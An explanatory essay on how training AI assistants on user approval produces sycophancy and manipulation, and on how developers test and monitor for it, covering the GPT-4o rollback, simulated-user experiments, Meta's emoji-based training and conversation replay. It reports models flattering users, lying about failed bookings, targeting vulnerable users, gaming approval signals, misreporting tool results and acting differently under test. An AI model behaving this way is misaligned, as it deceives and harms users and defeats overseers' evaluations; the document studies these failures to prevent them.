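| Live comparison with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

The expert testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

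The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI was convinced from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. By the time OpenAI recognised the problem, the update had gone out to a product with 500 million weekly users, a figure given in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

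In that account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account, from 2 May, adds that the update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately would have missed this combined effect.

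The live comparison is the most instructive part because it involved real users with their own questions. Its weakness was its measures, which were thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a favourable result was likely whether or not the advice had improved. Engineers face the same problem when they judge a recommender by ratings that the recommender has already influenced.

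Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the second account, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and live comparisons over its testers. With hindsight that seems right, but neither account reports how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If testers object to half of all releases, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. A specific test for sycophancy would have given OpenAI a better reason to delay the update.

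Afterwards, OpenAI added such a test to its release process. It also committed to treating behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking its release, even when live comparisons look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

Neither account measures what users came to believe or do. The episode is good evidence that a company can release a sycophantic model by accident, but it doesn't show how many people stayed angry with a friend or made a worse decision because of the model.

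### How training on approval can reward influence

OpenAI's mistake points to a wider problem with training on user feedback. A good rating doesn't show why the user gave it. An assistant can earn a thumbs-up by solving the user's problem, by flattering them, or by persuading them to want what it has already suggested.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines mathematically how training on human preferences can strengthen sycophancy . A simple example shows how selection can magnify a small tendency. Suppose that 10% of a model's draft answers flatter the user, and that the scoring system always prefers a flattering draft. If the developer keeps only the highest-scoring of several drafts, the share of flattering answers becomes:

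best of 4 drafts: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

best of 16 drafts: 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%

A real scoring system would prefer flattery less consistently, so the share would grow more slowly.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win approval from simulated users who wanted help with bookings, personal problems, risky decisions or political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. For example, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

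In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from the information it had about them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language were no worse than before. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 60 with these vulnerable users, but a fixed list of questions might not include any.

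Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the model's test scores but did not reduce the harm much. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began discouraging people from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

The experiments used only simulated users, in situations the researchers chose because they expected trouble. The results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would with real people.

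Meta later trained a model on the heart emojis that users attached to the Meta AI chatbot's replies (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). It first built a separate model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions when real users tried those versions.

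That is much better than any forecast of belief shifts described so far, so a test that needs few resources can predict some reactions very well. But a heart is an immediate response to a single reply, and the prediction model was trained on a million examples. Han and colleagues caution that slower outcomes, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict.

The researchers then trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts. The version trained most strongly for this received 28% more, up from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, because people often leave a heart when a chat ends warmly. A version trained with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The goodbyes were harmless, but they earned approval without better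 answers, as the simulated experiments had predicted.

Another team at Meta took a more cautious approach to improving chatbots for entertainment and companionship on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). The team found users' reactions too noisy to be the main training signal, so it relied mostly on trained annotators. This removes the chance to exploit an individual user's weaknesses, but the annotators chose the more engaging reply, which isn't necessarily the one that leaves people better off.

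### Releasing in stages and comparing versions

After testing, a developer can release a model to a small share of users and expand the release only if nothing goes wrong. If a product has 100 million conversations a day, 1% of users would have about a million. A problem that affects 1 in 1,000 conversations would occur about 1,000 times on the first day, so the developer could find it quickly while sparing most users. But the developer has to be looking for the problem, and OpenAI wasn't looking for the one in its GPT-4o update when it tried the update on a small group. People who volunteer for early access probably also differ from the users who will rely on the assistant most.

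The developer can also measure a new version's effect by randomly choosing which users get it. Nie and colleagues did this with eight new models between July 2024 and April 2025, comparing each with an existing one for seven days. Seven increased engagement, the best by 19.4% on a measure of how deeply people engaged. All eight had passed the team's earlier checks, but one showed no gain, so those checks can be wrong.

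A company could measure influence in the same way by asking some users for a rating before and after a conversation. The 109,000 people needed for 50 contexts are about 0.02% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025, so a live test could be affordable where a paid experiment would not. The company would still have to give some people a neutral assistant or none, because comparing two equally influential versions would show no difference.

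Getting users' consent to an experiment is harder than finding enough users. A student who asks for advice about a laptop has not agreed to an experiment on whether the advice changes her priorities. The company can ask permission, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. A reasonable compromise would be to recruit a panel of users who agree to answer occasional questions, assign them only to versions the company would be willing to release anyway, and explain afterwards what it measured.

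### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has also tested new models on conversations people have already had. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind to forecast its rate after release, then compared the forecast with the actual rate. Replay also helps because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A detector classified at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones.

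For nine kinds of forbidden content, Williams and colleagues compared replay with a test OpenAI already used, based on prompts that had caused trouble before. Across three releases, the rate of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the older test in 7 (54%).

However, a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Its accuracy varied between behaviours, including some of those most relevant to influence.

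| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful dependence or manipulating the user | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misreporting or inventing results from tools such as web search | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

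Replay gave good warning that misreported tool results would triple. But it forecast a slight fall in the rate of dependence and manipulation, which rose to about two and a half times its old level. The researchers committed to these forecasts before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after GPT-5.4's release.

The largest errors seem to have come mainly from differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is some evidence that old conversations can represent new ones, at least when two similar models are released within months of each other. A bigger change in what assistants can do might alter people's messages much more.

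Replay can also miss events below a certain frequency, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts at about 1 in 200,000 messages. An event at that rate could still occur 500 times in 100 million messages. Replay also can't measure influence directly, because no user reads the new replies. At most, a developer could score them for one-sidedness, which tracked the effect of advice in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

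The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed account details and identifying information. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on its models, such as a shop's AI assistant. People who refuse to share their data may also have the most sensitive questions. Including their conversations would make the forecast more representative but would break OpenAI's promise to them.

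Outsiders can't access these conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried replay with WildChat, the public collection whose users had agreed to its release. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, according to Williams and colleagues. That is accurate enough to be useful to an independent auditor. But the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, so they include few of the long, personal exchanges in which influence might build up.

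### Watching for problems after release

Once a model is in use, a developer can also search its conversations for signs of trouble. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models look for ChatGPT users whose mood had worsened during a chat, and then judge whether the assistant was responsible. The assistant was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behavior in these conversations as in others. In one, it kept giving advice to a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The search found this conversation because the user grew more anxious, although the rule the assistant broke exists to protect the other person.

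The models also found mistakes that users didn't seem to have noticed, and newer models were better at this than older ones. Still, "twice as likely" might mean 2% instead of 1%, in which case nearly all the selected conversations would be fine. This kind of monitoring also can't begin until some people have received the bad advice.

The main weakness of looking for influence in conversations where the user seems unhappy is that successful flattery improves the user's mood. A student who is told she was right to shout at her flatmate may leave the chat feeling better, and so may someone who has just been talked into buying an expensive laptop. To find such cases, a developer would also have to check a random sample of conversations in which the user seemed happy. A machine would then have to read the private conversations of people who have given no sign that anything is wrong.
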